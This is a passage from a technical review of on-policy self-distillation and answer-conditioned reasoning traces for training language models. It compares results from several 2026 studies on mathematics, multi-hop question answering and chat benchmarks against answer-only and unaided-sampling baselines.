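The first correction does what the method is meant to do, which is to correct the student at the point where it went wrong. The teacher leaves "24" alone because 12 × 2 is 24. The change to "Wait" is less desirable. Later experiments found that teachers often make such words less likely, although one might expect a teacher with the answer 8 in its prompt to favour "Wait" after "24".

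### The first results

Zhao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on up to 30,000 mathematics problems with solutions. The table gives average accuracy in percent on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

| Model | No training | Fine-tuning on the solutions | GRPO, best checkpoints | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
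| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

OPSD used one attempt per problem, cut off at 1,024 tokens, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. OPSD also avoids the stall that affects STaR and GRPO, because a failed attempt still receives a correction at every token. But OPSD is less efficient than the token counts suggest. Robert and Qader cite timings in which one OPSD step took nearly twice as long as a GRPO step at an equal budget.

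The gains at step 100 are 5.4 points for the smallest model but 0.2 and 1.6 for the others. The last column is higher because it uses the checkpoint with the highest test score on each benchmark. Robert and Qader warn that with only 30 problems per competition, scores from two random seeds can differ by up to 15 points. Zhao and colleagues reduce this noise by averaging 12 attempts per problem.

The teacher and student also differ in whether they use Qwen3's *thinking mode*, in which the model writes a long exploratory passage before the solution. With the mode off, the model writes the solution directly. Zhao and colleagues turned thinking on for the teacher and off for the student's training attempts, then tested the student with thinking on. The student may therefore have learned from the teacher's thinking mode as well as from the solution.

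### Losses in models that think at length

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) kept thinking mode on throughout, and all five models they trained got worse on the same three competitions. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative loss of 17%, and OLMo-7B-Think's fell least, from 61.2% to 60.4%. When Qwen3-4B made its training attempts with thinking mode off, its accuracy stayed at about 59%.

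To find out whether the solution was responsible, they also trained Qwen3-1.7B with a larger teacher, with and without the solution.

| Teacher | Average accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B (%) |
|---|---|
| None (no training) | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, problem only | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, with the solution | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, with the solution | 30.8 |

The larger teacher produced a gain of 2 points without the solution and a loss of about 2 with it. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, ran a similar comparison with thinking off. A stronger teacher raised the student's average on seven benchmarks from 35.6% to 53.6% without the solutions and to 51.2% with them.

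In Kaur and colleagues' experiments, giving the teacher the full solution did more harm than giving it only the final answer, and shortened the students' responses to about 80% of their original length. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the untrained ones or better. They did worse at 32,000 tokens and above, where the untrained models benefit from continuing to explore.

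Kaur and colleagues suspect that the teacher discourages reconsideration. They scored the same attempts with two teachers, one of which had the solution. In an attempt heading for a wrong answer, the student wrote "But wait", and the teacher with the solution gave "wait" less than a hundredth of the probability the student gave it. In another attempt, which ended correctly, that teacher gave a "but" about 1/330,000 of the student's probability. Students trained by the larger teacher with the solution used "wait" 2.5 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 3.8 for those whose teacher saw only the problem. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) likewise reports that the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B fell along with its use of such words.

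That doesn't show that losing these words causes the drop in accuracy. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) found that teachers penalise the words whether the student's attempts have thinking on or off, but accuracy dropped only when the attempts had thinking on. Removing the penalty on these words had little effect on accuracy or on how often students used them. However, the researchers tested this only on students with thinking off, whose accuracy had not dropped.

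### Solutions to a different problem

If a teacher passes on what it knows about a problem, giving it the solution to a different problem should stop the method from working. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) made this swap in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* and changed nothing else about the training. They gave the teacher another problem with its solution and told it that this was neither a solution nor a hint for the current problem. The results below are average accuracies, in percent, on the same three competitions.

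| Model | No training | Solution to the same problem | Solution to another problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.9 | 40.5 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.7 | 23.1 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4 | 31.1 | 41.4 |

The wrong solution worked at least as well as the right one on average, and for the largest model it worked ten points better. (The two larger models score so low before training because they took the tests with thinking off.)

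Ichihara and colleagues then varied the material given to Qwen3-4B's teacher.

| Material besides the problem | Average accuracy of Qwen3-4B (%) |
|---|---|
| One algebra example, the same for every problem | 28.5 |
| The same example with an error that changes its answer | 29.6 |
| The same example in a wordier version | 26.0 |
| Physics examples | 15.9 |
| The current problem's final answer only | 15.3 |
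| A worked example of 1 + 1 | 4.3 |
| Nothing | 0.8 |

Giving the teacher the same example for every problem worked, even when the example contained a mistake. But the physics examples, the bare answer and the trivial sum all left the student scoring below the 18.7% it had before training. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that a substantial mathematical solution changes how the teacher scores text in general. They trained only one model per condition, so the smaller differences mean little.

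The collapse in the bottom row is puzzling, because a teacher with the same weights, thinking mode and prompt as the student should give every token the same probability as the student does, which would leave the student unchanged. Some other difference in the set-up must have caused the collapse, and it may have affected the other rows too.

### The teacher as a switch for thinking

He et al. propose that the teacher conveys no knowledge and only changes how much the student thinks. The student thinks less when it moves towards a teacher that has a solution, and more when it moves away. On this account, OPSD's gains come from moving away, although its loss is supposed to move the student towards the teacher.

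The explanation lies in a detail of the loss. Zhao and colleagues found that a few stylistic words dominated it, so they capped the amount that any single token can add. Token $v$ contributes $p_0(v)\log\big(p_0(v)/p_\theta(v)\big)$ to the KL divergence, where $p_0$ is the teacher with the solution. Once this exceeds the cap, the contribution is constant and no longer pulls the student's probability up. He and colleagues show that training then moves the student towards a different target:

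$$p_{\text{target}}(v) = \begin{cases} Q\,p_\theta(v) & \text{if } v \text{ is over the cap} \\ p_0(v) + Q\,p_\theta(v) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $Q$ is the teacher's total probability for the tokens over the cap. Since $Q$ is at most 1, those tokens can't gain probability, even though they are the tokens the teacher favours most relative to the student.

In the pens attempt, suppose "So" is the only alternative to "Wait". The student gives "So" a probability of 0.70 and the teacher gives it 0.90, which puts it over the cap. Its target is therefore 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63, which leaves 0.37 for "Wait". Without the cap, "Wait" would fall from 0.30 towards 0.10, but with the cap it rises. By the same calculation, the mistaken "×" rises from 0.60 to 0.64. The cap therefore makes the student more likely to reconsider, but it also undoes the useful correction to "×".

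Their experiments, with thinking off for both teacher and student, fit this account. Without the cap, Qwen3-1.7B moved closer to its teacher, its responses shrank from 3,900 to 2,500 tokens, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%. With a very low cap, the students moved away from their teachers. Qwen3-8B's responses grew from 5,800 to 13,200 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 26.3% to 49.6%.

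He and colleagues then pushed students away from the teacher on purpose, with the target

$$p_{\text{target}}(v) \propto p_\theta(v)\left(\frac{p_\theta(v)}{p_0(v)}\right)^n$$

where $n$ sets the strength of the push. With $n = 1$, the target for "Wait" is 0.62. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 14.4% to 41.0% for the smallest model, from 23.1% to 67.1% for the middle one and from 27.1% to 73.8% for the largest. Solutions to other problems worked too, giving 40.0%, 60.4% and 71.5%. Right and wrong solutions also changed the teacher's probabilities in the same direction for over 91% of the tokens that both clearly affected. Too strong a push was disastrous, however. With $n = 1$, every response eventually ran into the limit of 32,000 tokens, and accuracy fell to zero.

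The gains look less remarkable beside the same models' scores in thinking mode. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the models scored 51.5%, 74.9% and 75.8% on AIME 2024 in that mode before this training. Pushing them away from the teacher therefore seems mainly to have restored an ability they already had, so that they could use it with thinking off.

Longer thinking alone isn't enough either. When the teacher had only a final answer that matched the student's, pushing the student away from the teacher also made the student's responses much longer, but accuracy rose by less than two points. He and colleagues say this is because a full solution makes the teacher much less likely to use words such as "wait" and "check", while a matching answer mainly makes it more likely to end the response.

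### Evidence that the right solution adds something

Zhang and colleagues measured what giving the teacher a solution adds when the teacher already differs from the student by having thinking turned on. They prepared six kinds of reference for each problem, all with the same final answer, and trained Qwen3-1.7B with each kind. The table shows the gain over the untrained model on 384 held-out problems for some of these references and two controls.

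| Material besides the problem | Gain after 100 steps (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 |
| Another problem's answer | 1.7 |
| The right answer | 2.4 |
| A polished solution | 3.1 |
| A complete reasoning trace | 2.4 |

More than half of the largest gain came without a reference. The polished solution's extra 1.3 points are no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. With a different model, SmolLM3-3B, students trained with a complete trace scored 2.0 points higher after 50 steps than those trained without a reference.

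Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the polished solution with one of similar length for another problem, which lowered accuracy by about 2 points. This conflicts with Ichihara and colleagues' finding that the swap made little difference for the same model. Both results come from single training runs. The explicit warning in Ichihara and colleagues' prompt may also have stopped the teacher from using the example as a hint.

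A teacher may be able to use the solution to reach the right answer without giving useful feedback on someone else's attempt. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qwen3 models continued attempts that already contained a mistake. Having the solution raised their success rate by 22.5 to 26 points, while having another problem's solution lowered it. But when asked whether each unfinished attempt was correct so far, models that had the solution caught only 13% to 25.5% of the faulty ones. OPSD trains on the gap between teacher and student, and this gap was also mostly no better than chance at telling wrong attempts from right ones.

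The same paper also tests teachers that aren't given the solution. With thinking on for the teacher and off for the student, in both training and tests, students of these teachers outperformed those whose teachers had the solution, by 15.2 points with Qwen3-4B and 8.6 with Qwen3-8B. With thinking on for both, a teacher without the solution is identical to the student and can't teach it anything. In that setting, ordinary OPSD lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 3.6 points, but Purified OPSD, a variant that discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the reference alone, raised it by 0.7 to 1.9. This gain can't come from a difference in thinking mode, so it is the best evidence that solutions contribute something, though a solution to a different problem might have produced the same gain.

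### Showing the teacher less

Since full solutions did the most harm in models that think at length, an obvious fix is to show the teacher less. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, replacing the solution, which averaged 657 tokens, with hints of 18 to 39 tokens. For the pens problem, a hint might name a strategy ("find the cost of equal groups"), describe the problem without suggesting a method ("a total that depends on how often an offer repeats"), or give only a category ("arithmetic with prices"). As in the original experiments, only the teacher had thinking turned on during training. The figures are average accuracy in percent on the three competitions, using the best checkpoint for each benchmark.

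| Model | No training | Full solution | Strategy | Description | Category | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.9 | 43.9 | 40.8 | 42.8 | 43.6 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.3 | 63.4 | 64.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 66.9 | 67.2 | 66.8 |

For the two larger models, every hint did better than the full solution, while the smallest model did best with the full solution. The differences are small but fairly stable. With scores averaged over all checkpoints, the description and the category beat the full solution in each of three training runs for both larger models, by 0.5 to 1.0 point on average. A category gives almost no information about how to solve a particular problem, so its success suggests that the details of the solution matter little.

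Another repair keeps the solution but hides parts of it. In Liu, Delafrooz Noroozi and Madhow (2026), in *MASS*, the concern is that a teacher with one complete solution favours that route over other valid ones, a dependence much like anchoring. Their method works as follows:

1. It splits the solution into short spans at punctuation marks and makes several copies, each with different spans hidden at random.
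2. The teacher scores the student's attempt once with each copy.
3. The student learns from the average of these scores. If $m_k(s)$ is the $k$-th masked copy and there are $K$ copies, the average is

$$\bar p_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_0(\cdot \mid x, m_k(s), r_{<t})$$

4. A weight between 0 and 1 reduces a correction if it is small compared with the random variation between copies.
5. When the same problem comes up again, the method adjusts which spans it hides, according to how much hiding each one changed the teacher's scores.

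Suppose the solution to the pens problem reads "12 pens make 4 groups. Each group costs £2. The total is £8." A teacher that can read the first sentence might give "÷" a probability of 0.9 after "12", while one that can't might give it 0.5. The average, 0.7, still favours division but leaves more probability for another method, such as working out the price of one pen.

Liu and colleagues checked whether averaging has this effect by measuring the teacher's support for a second correct solution it had not seen. Hiding parts of a single copy hardly changed this support, but averaging over several copies raised it considerably. The table gives the students' average accuracy in percent on the three competitions.

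| Model | No training | OPSD | MASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.0 | 41.2 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 62.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.0 | 69.0 | 73.2 |
| OLMo-7B | 61.3 | 63.1 | 68.1 |

MASS beat OPSD by 4 to 5 points with all four models, a larger improvement than Tian and colleagues got from hints. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B kept improving over 250 training steps with MASS, while with OPSD it peaked early and then declined. But the evaluation is noisy. The untrained Qwen3-8B scores 66.0% in this evaluation and 61.8% in Zhao and colleagues' tests on the same competitions, a difference about as large as the gain from masking.

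The main comparison also doesn't include a teacher given masked solutions to other problems, so it can't show that the visible parts of the right solution taught the student anything. Students trained with MASS wrote longer responses than those trained with OPSD and kept using words like "wait" and "perhaps". Masking may therefore help mainly by making the teacher less confident.

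## Comparison with answer-only training and with unaided sampling

Many of the gains so far were measured with one kind of test and one comparison. A student trained on answer-conditioned traces can do better than it did before training, yet worse than if it had been trained on bare answers or on traces the same teacher wrote without seeing the answer.

### What could count as better reasoning

The usual measure is accuracy on new questions from the training dataset. This measure is the easiest to raise without better reasoning, because a student can learn patterns in the dataset, such as the usual form of its answers. *Transfer*, the accuracy on datasets that the student did not train on, is harder to raise that way. Pass@k and single-attempt accuracy can also diverge, as they did with DAIL. A human or model grader must check separately whether the steps are valid.

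*Calibration* is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues, in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, sample ten answers to each question, take the most common one as the model's answer, and use its share of the ten as the confidence. They sort the answers into ten bins by confidence and compute the *expected calibration error*:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

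Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the number of questions, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a student answers ten questions with 90% confidence and gets six right, then answers ten more with 50% confidence and gets five right. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the error is 0.15.

### What to compare with

A fair test needs at least three baselines. The untrained model shows whether training helped at all. Answer-only training shows whether the traces helped, since the student could have learned something from the answers alone. Forward traces, which the same teacher generates without seeing the answer and with the same amount of compute, show whether seeing the answer helped.

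The STaR experiments included versions of all three, though not with equal resources, and the CROP experiments included the last two. The main comparison in ExPO was with expert solutions, and in TraceForge it was with traces from another model family. DAIL used problems on which the model had failed every attempt, so unaided sampling would have provided no correct solutions to train on.

"Without traces" can also mean different things. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) uses two datasets of 20,480 mathematics examples that differ only in whether they include the teacher's thinking. The version without the thinking still has a step-by-step summary before the answer, so this baseline contains much more information than a bare answer such as "8".

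Equal compute is also hard to define. If a forward attempt uses $c$ tokens and passes the filter with probability $p$, a usable trace takes $c/p$ tokens on average, so showing the model the answer saves the most tokens on hard questions, where $p$ is low.

Better sampling can reduce that saving. The method in *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) steers some attempts away from the model's usual next steps and uses the gold answer only to check the results. With the same number of completed traces, it solved 37% more problems than ordinary sampling, at an estimated 30% lower cost per accepted trace. A comparison with plain repeated sampling may therefore overstate the advantage of answer-conditioned generation.

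### Traces against bare answers

Zhu and colleagues compared training on forward traces with training on bare answers across 18 tasks, using LLaMA-2-7B as the student. Traces lowered accuracy on 11 tasks, such as classifying news stories and working out which person a sentence refers to. They raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four mathematics datasets and also helped on two sets of school science questions.

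To find out why, the researchers replaced each trace with placeholder tokens of the same length. The losses disappeared, so they came from the content of the traces and not the extra text. The researchers also read 100 cases in which the answer-only student was right and the trace-trained student was wrong. In 57 the reasoning was illogical, in 18 it missed the point of the task, and in 23 it only restated the question. One student had to classify the kind of answer that "What position did Willie Davis play in baseball?" called for. It reasoned that the question was about a position and chose "entity", but the dataset's label was "human beings". It's hard to see what useful steps a trace could have added there.

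Training on traces helped more on harder tasks. Zhu and colleagues fit a line that predicts the gain from the accuracy of answer-only training. The printed formula has a plus sign, which would mean a gain of at least 67 points on every task, so the sign must be a mistake. With a minus sign, the predicted gain reaches zero when answer-only accuracy is about 84%. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because a student that already scores 95% has little room to improve.

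Training on traces improved calibration on 12 of the 18 tasks. Over the five tasks with the largest improvements, the average calibration error was 0.51 after answer-only training and 0.06 after training on traces. The gains in calibration and accuracy had a correlation of 0.97. This may be partly arithmetic, because if a student gives the same answer all ten times, its confidence is 100% and its calibration error equals its error rate. Any rise in accuracy then lowers the calibration error by the same amount.

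The results were similar with other students, prompts and teachers. But all the traces came from forward generation, where the teacher doesn't see the answer, so the results show when traces help but not how showing the teacher the answer would affect them.

### Gains that carry over to other questions

The MuSiQue experiments in *Beyond the Answer* include both kinds of trace. Li and colleagues define the value of a set of traces as the student's score after training on them, minus its score after training on the same examples with the traces removed:

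$$\text{Util}(c) = M\big(\text{Train}(c)\big) - M\big(\text{Train}(c_\varnothing)\big)$$

where $c$ is the training set, $c_\varnothing$ is the same set without traces and $M$ is a score on a chosen test. Everything else, including how often each example appears, has to stay the same. The value can be positive on one test and negative on another.

In REDIST, the student first attempts each question four times, using the passages that come with it. If the best attempt is right, a larger model revises it against the passages, without being given the gold answer separately. If it is wrong, the larger model also gets the gold answer and repairs the reasoning. REDIST then keeps the candidate that makes the gold answer most probable under a frozen copy of the student.

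The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores in percent. The training questions came only from MuSiQue. 2Wiki and HotpotQA are similar tests, and QuALITY has multiple-choice questions about long texts.

| Training | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 | 50.3 | 62.3 |
| Answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| The student's own correct traces | 42.6 | 52.1 | 51.2 | 62.7 |
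| STaR-style, with the answer as a hint | 51.0 | 61.3 | 58.3 | 58.7 |
| The student's own traces, chosen by the frozen copy | 55.2 | 57.7 | 55.0 | – |
| REDIST without repairs | 57.7 | 62.6 | 57.6 | – |
| REDIST, rewritten without the student's attempt | 55.4 | 48.3 | 57.0 | – |
| REDIST | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 64.0 |

On MuSiQue itself, REDIST beats answer-only training by only 2.2 points, which is within the noise for 1,000 test questions. On 2Wiki, it leads by 20.7 points, so testing only on MuSiQue would greatly understate the benefit of the traces.

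Only the repairs use the gold answer. Removing them while keeping the same questions lowered the score by less than a point on MuSiQue and by about 6 points on each of the two similar tests. This is fairly good evidence that answer-conditioned traces can help with transfer. The larger model's ability can't explain the whole result, because the same model did much worse on 2Wiki when it rewrote the reasoning without seeing the student's attempt.

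Each row represents a complete training recipe, however, so the rows may differ in more than their traces and don't directly measure the quantity that Li and colleagues define. The advantage over answer-only training still holds for all four students tested, on both MuSiQue and 2Wiki.

### When answer-only training stops the thinking

Answer-only training can be an unfairly weak baseline for a model that already reasons at length. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* fine-tuned four such models on chemistry questions, using responses that contained an explanation and an answer but no separate thinking passage. It counted how often each model still wrote a complete thinking passage, whether or not the steps were right.

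On chemistry questions, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped writing thinking passages altogether, while their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B wrote a complete thinking passage only 60% of the time. It was right 98% of the time when it did and 80% of the time overall, which implies that it was right only about half the time when it didn't. Some of that difference could arise because the model kept thinking mainly on questions that suited it, but the loss of thinking probably also lowered its accuracy.

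Results depended heavily on whether the training data represented missing thinking as an empty passage or left the passage out. Llama-R1-8B kept complete thinking on 71% of chemistry questions with an empty passage and on none without one. Qwen3-8B, however, did better on GSM8K with the passage left out.

One remedy that needs no traces is to exclude the empty thinking passage from the loss, so that training no longer rewards the model for skipping its thinking. This preserved much more thinking in three of the four models. With this change, Qwen3-8B's best chemistry accuracy was 44% to 47%, compared with 55% after training on traces from GPT-5-mini. Training on traces did not always preserve thinking either. After training on GPT-5-mini's traces, OLMo-3-7B completed its thinking on only 22% of GSM8K problems.

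A trace-trained student can therefore outperform an answer-only student just because it still generates reasoning before its answer. This may explain part of REDIST's lead over answer-only training, and a baseline that ignores the empty passage would help test that.

### Unaided sampling for chat responses

Peng and colleagues compared their answer-conditioned traces with forward traces on 16,000 chat queries. For the forward traces, the teacher reasoned from the query alone, either once or three times. When it made three attempts, it also judged which was best. The table gives ArenaHard scores with two teachers, each of which also served as the judge.

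| Training traces | Qwen3-Max | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One forward trace | 45.2 | 37.8 |
| Best of three forward traces | 46.7 | 39.2 |
| Plain answer-conditioned | 44.0 | 35.4 |
| Suppression | 45.5 | 36.9 |
| Stronger suppression | 45.8 | 37.5 |
| SSR | 48.2 | 39.6 |
| SSR-D | 55.1 | 44.0 |

With both teachers, plain answer-conditioned traces did worse than a single forward trace. SSR, which writes a skeleton first, beat the best of three by 1.5 points with one teacher and 0.4 points with the other.

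SSR-D's lead is much larger, at 8.4 and 4.8 points, but only its teacher had extra training. Measuring how much of the lead comes from seeing the answer would require a forward teacher fine-tuned on the same amount of good traces.

Three forward attempts take more compute than one answer-conditioned trace, but in the main experiments the "gold" responses also took a lot of compute to produce, because Qwen3-Max wrote and repeatedly revised them. That additional compute matters only to someone who doesn't already have good responses and has to generate them.

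### Unaided sampling in mathematics and code

The experiment by Lee and colleagues is still the most closely matched comparison of the two kinds of trace. Forward traces beat answer-conditioned ones by 16 points on MATH-500. They also did better when other models wrote the traces for Qwen3-8B, by 10.2 points with GLM-Z1-9B and 14.8 points with a Nemotron model.

Programming gave a similar result. Qwen3-8B wrote solutions to 379 problems, with and without the reference program in view, and the researchers kept only solutions that passed their tests. The student trained on the forward traces, which were written without the reference program, solved 68.3% of MBPP+ problems, while the student trained on the answer-conditioned traces solved 58.8%. About 13% of the answer-conditioned traces quoted the reference program word for word within their first fifth, compared with 1.3% of the forward traces.

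But Lee and colleagues trained only on problems that the teacher had solved both with and without seeing the answer. Their matched comparison therefore could not test the best argument for showing the answer, which is that it can produce solutions to problems that forward sampling misses.

Lee and colleagues tested that advantage separately with a version of STaR. One student trained only on correct forward traces, and the other also trained on hinted traces for the problems that forward sampling had failed to solve. Adding the hinted traces lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 95.2% to 91.2%, and that of a weaker DeepSeek model from 92.2% to 90.7%. For these models, covering more problems did not make up for the harm from the hinted traces. The obvious next test would be to use their better prompt, which tells the teacher to derive the answer first, on the failed problems, but they tried it only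 on problems the teacher could already solve.

In REDIST, by contrast, STaR-style training beat training on the student's own correct traces by 8 points on MuSiQue. The starting scores may explain this difference. Qwen3-8B began at 34% on MuSiQue, where the second tries could add many questions, and at 95% on MATH-500, where there was little left to gain. MuSiQue's passages also contain the facts, so a teacher given the answer mostly has to connect them.

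The Variational Reasoning experiments on mathematics also favoured showing the teacher the answer, but the researchers fine-tuned the teacher first and kept only its highest-weighted traces. Lee and colleagues used a teacher without this fine-tuning and kept the first trace that passed. Both results can be right, because the first procedure was more careful than the second.

### A tutor with the solution

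One way to use a reference solution is to let the teacher work unaided and show the solution only to a second model. Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, call their version SPLICE. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model writes the trace, and Gemini 2.5 Pro acts as a tutor:

1. The tutor compares the finished attempt with the reference solution.
2. If the attempt fails, the tutor finds the last useful paragraph and deletes everything after it.
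3. It adds a hint in the writer's own style. The first hints only name the next goal, and later ones reveal more if the writer stays stuck.
4. The writer continues from there until several checks all accept the solution.

The writer often ignored hints, so the researchers blocked words such as "Wait" and "But", along with the token that ends the thinking, for the 200 tokens after a hint. The method still failed on 370 of the 2,500 olympiad and AIME problems.

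The student was Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The table gives its accuracy on 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026 and its results on 45 proof problems, graded from 0 to 7. The student attempted each proof problem 32 times, for 1,440 attempts in all.

| Training traces | Number of traces | AIME accuracy (%) | Mean proof score | Proofs scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unaided attempts | 2,500 | 60.6 | 0.97 | 20 |
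| Correct unaided attempts only | 768 | 59.9 | 1.04 | 29 |
| SPLICE, all accepted traces | 2,130 | 61.5 | 1.21 | 25 |
| SPLICE, without defective traces | 2,009 | 64.4 | 1.15 | 41 |

The proof scores matter most because they come from graders who read the argument, while nearly all the other comparisons check only final answers. SPLICE improved the proof scores, though from a very low level. Most of the gain on AIME appeared only after the researchers removed 121 defective traces, such as ones the software had truncated for length.

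However, the forward baseline was weak because the writer had only one attempt at each problem, while SPLICE gave it many continuations and help from another strong model. Repeated sampling on the same budget would have produced more than 768 correct traces. Gemini may also have contributed its own mathematics through the hints.

### Explaining every answer or only the failures

*Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using the answer on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in 14 subjects. DeepSeek V4 models wrote the traces for three students with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Students did worse when the teacher explained a given answer to every question than when they trained on ordinary forward traces. They did slightly better than with forward traces, at 52.5% against 51.6%, when the teacher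 saw the answer only after a failed attempt and was asked to correct its reasoning.

That advantage disappeared when the students had half as many thinking tokens, with 52.7% for corrected traces and 52.8% for forward ones. Each figure comes from a single run per student, so the two methods are practically equal.

Adding bare answers to the traces had a clearer effect, so the two need not be alternatives. When each round of training included 256 answer-only examples alongside 1,024 traces, average accuracy rose to 55.1%, even with randomly chosen questions. The added answers made up only 256 of about 2.5 million tokens. Li and colleagues gave answer tokens extra weight, which helped on 2Wiki but slightly lowered the score on MuSiQue.

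### Reference solutions as temporary hints

Reinforcement learning has a natural unaided baseline, which is the same training without hints. Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, use reference solutions in this way. Their method, RGPO, adjusts the hint for each problem:

1. In the first pass through the data, the model attempts every problem without help.
2. If all its attempts at a problem fail, the next pass reveals the first part of the reference solution. Each further failure reveals another part, and each success hides one.
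3. The model makes some attempts with the hint and some without. A hinted attempt counts only if it scores higher than every unhinted one.
4. The model trains on the successful hinted attempts with the hint removed from the prompt, as in STaR, and trains on the unhinted ones by ordinary reinforcement learning.

For the pens problem, the first hint might be "12/3", and the model would have to work out the rest.

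Let $p$ be the chance that an unhinted attempt succeeds and $s$ the chance that a hinted one does after the others fail. With $K$ unhinted and $K_g$ hinted attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^{K}(1-s)^{K_g}$$

compared with $1-(1-p)^{K+K_g}$ if all the attempts are unhinted. The hint helps whenever $s$ is larger than $p$. If $p$ is 1% and $s$ is 20%, four attempts of each kind find a right answer 61% of the time, while eight unhinted attempts find one 8% of the time. But "success" here means a right final answer, and a hint that includes the answer can push $s$ close to 1 without any sound reasoning.

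Phan and colleagues saw this happen when they always showed the full hint to a model that reasons about images. The model soon learned to answer in a few tokens, which earned high rewards in training, but it did poorly without the hint.

The experiments with Qwen2.5-3B used eight attempts per problem, half of them hinted. The average score on four mathematics tests was 16.1% before training, 19.7% after GRPO and 26.8% after RGPO. On three tests in other subjects, the average was 28.3% both before training and after GRPO, and 32.2% after RGPO. RGPO also beat six other methods that use outside guidance. The best of these, HINT, averaged 21.8% in mathematics and 29.9% in the other subjects.

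These gains may come from better formatting as well as better reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, RGPO raised the score from 11.4% to 14.7%. Both scores are so far below random guessing that the model must often have failed to give a usable answer.

### The comparisons side by side

Changes are in percentage points, except for ArenaHard scores. A plus sign means the student did better with the listed traces than with the baseline.

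| Study | Student | Trace source | Baseline | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B | Forward traces from GPT-3.5 | Answers only | Over +40 on four mathematics sets; lower on 11 of 18 tasks |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | REDIST | Answers only | +2.2 on MuSiQue, +20.7 on 2Wiki |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | REDIST | REDIST without repairs | +0.7 on MuSiQue, +6.0 on 2Wiki |
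| *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5-mini | No traces, empty thinking ignored in the loss | +8 to +11 on chemistry |
| Peng and colleagues | Chat model | Plain answer-conditioned, Qwen3-Max | One forward trace | −1.2 on ArenaHard |
| Peng and colleagues | Chat model | SSR, Qwen3-Max | Best of three forward traces | +1.5 on ArenaHard |
| Peng and colleagues | Chat model | SSR-D, specially trained teacher | Best of three forward traces | +8.4 on ArenaHard |
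| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Answer-conditioned, same model | Forward traces for the same problems | −16.2 on MATH-500 |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Forward traces plus hinted second tries | Forward traces only | −4.0 on MATH-500 |
| Zhou, Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Original traces plus answer-conditioned ones | Original traces plus forward ones | +7.5 on five mathematics tests |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Attempts repaired by a tutor with the solution | Correct unaided attempts | +4.5 on AIME |
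| Goncharov and colleagues | Three models, 3–4 billion parameters | Failed attempts corrected with the answer | Forward traces | +0.9 or −0.1 on MMLU-Pro, depending on the token limit |
| Phan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Own attempts with partial solutions as hints | GRPO without hints | +7.1 in mathematics, +3.9 elsewhere |
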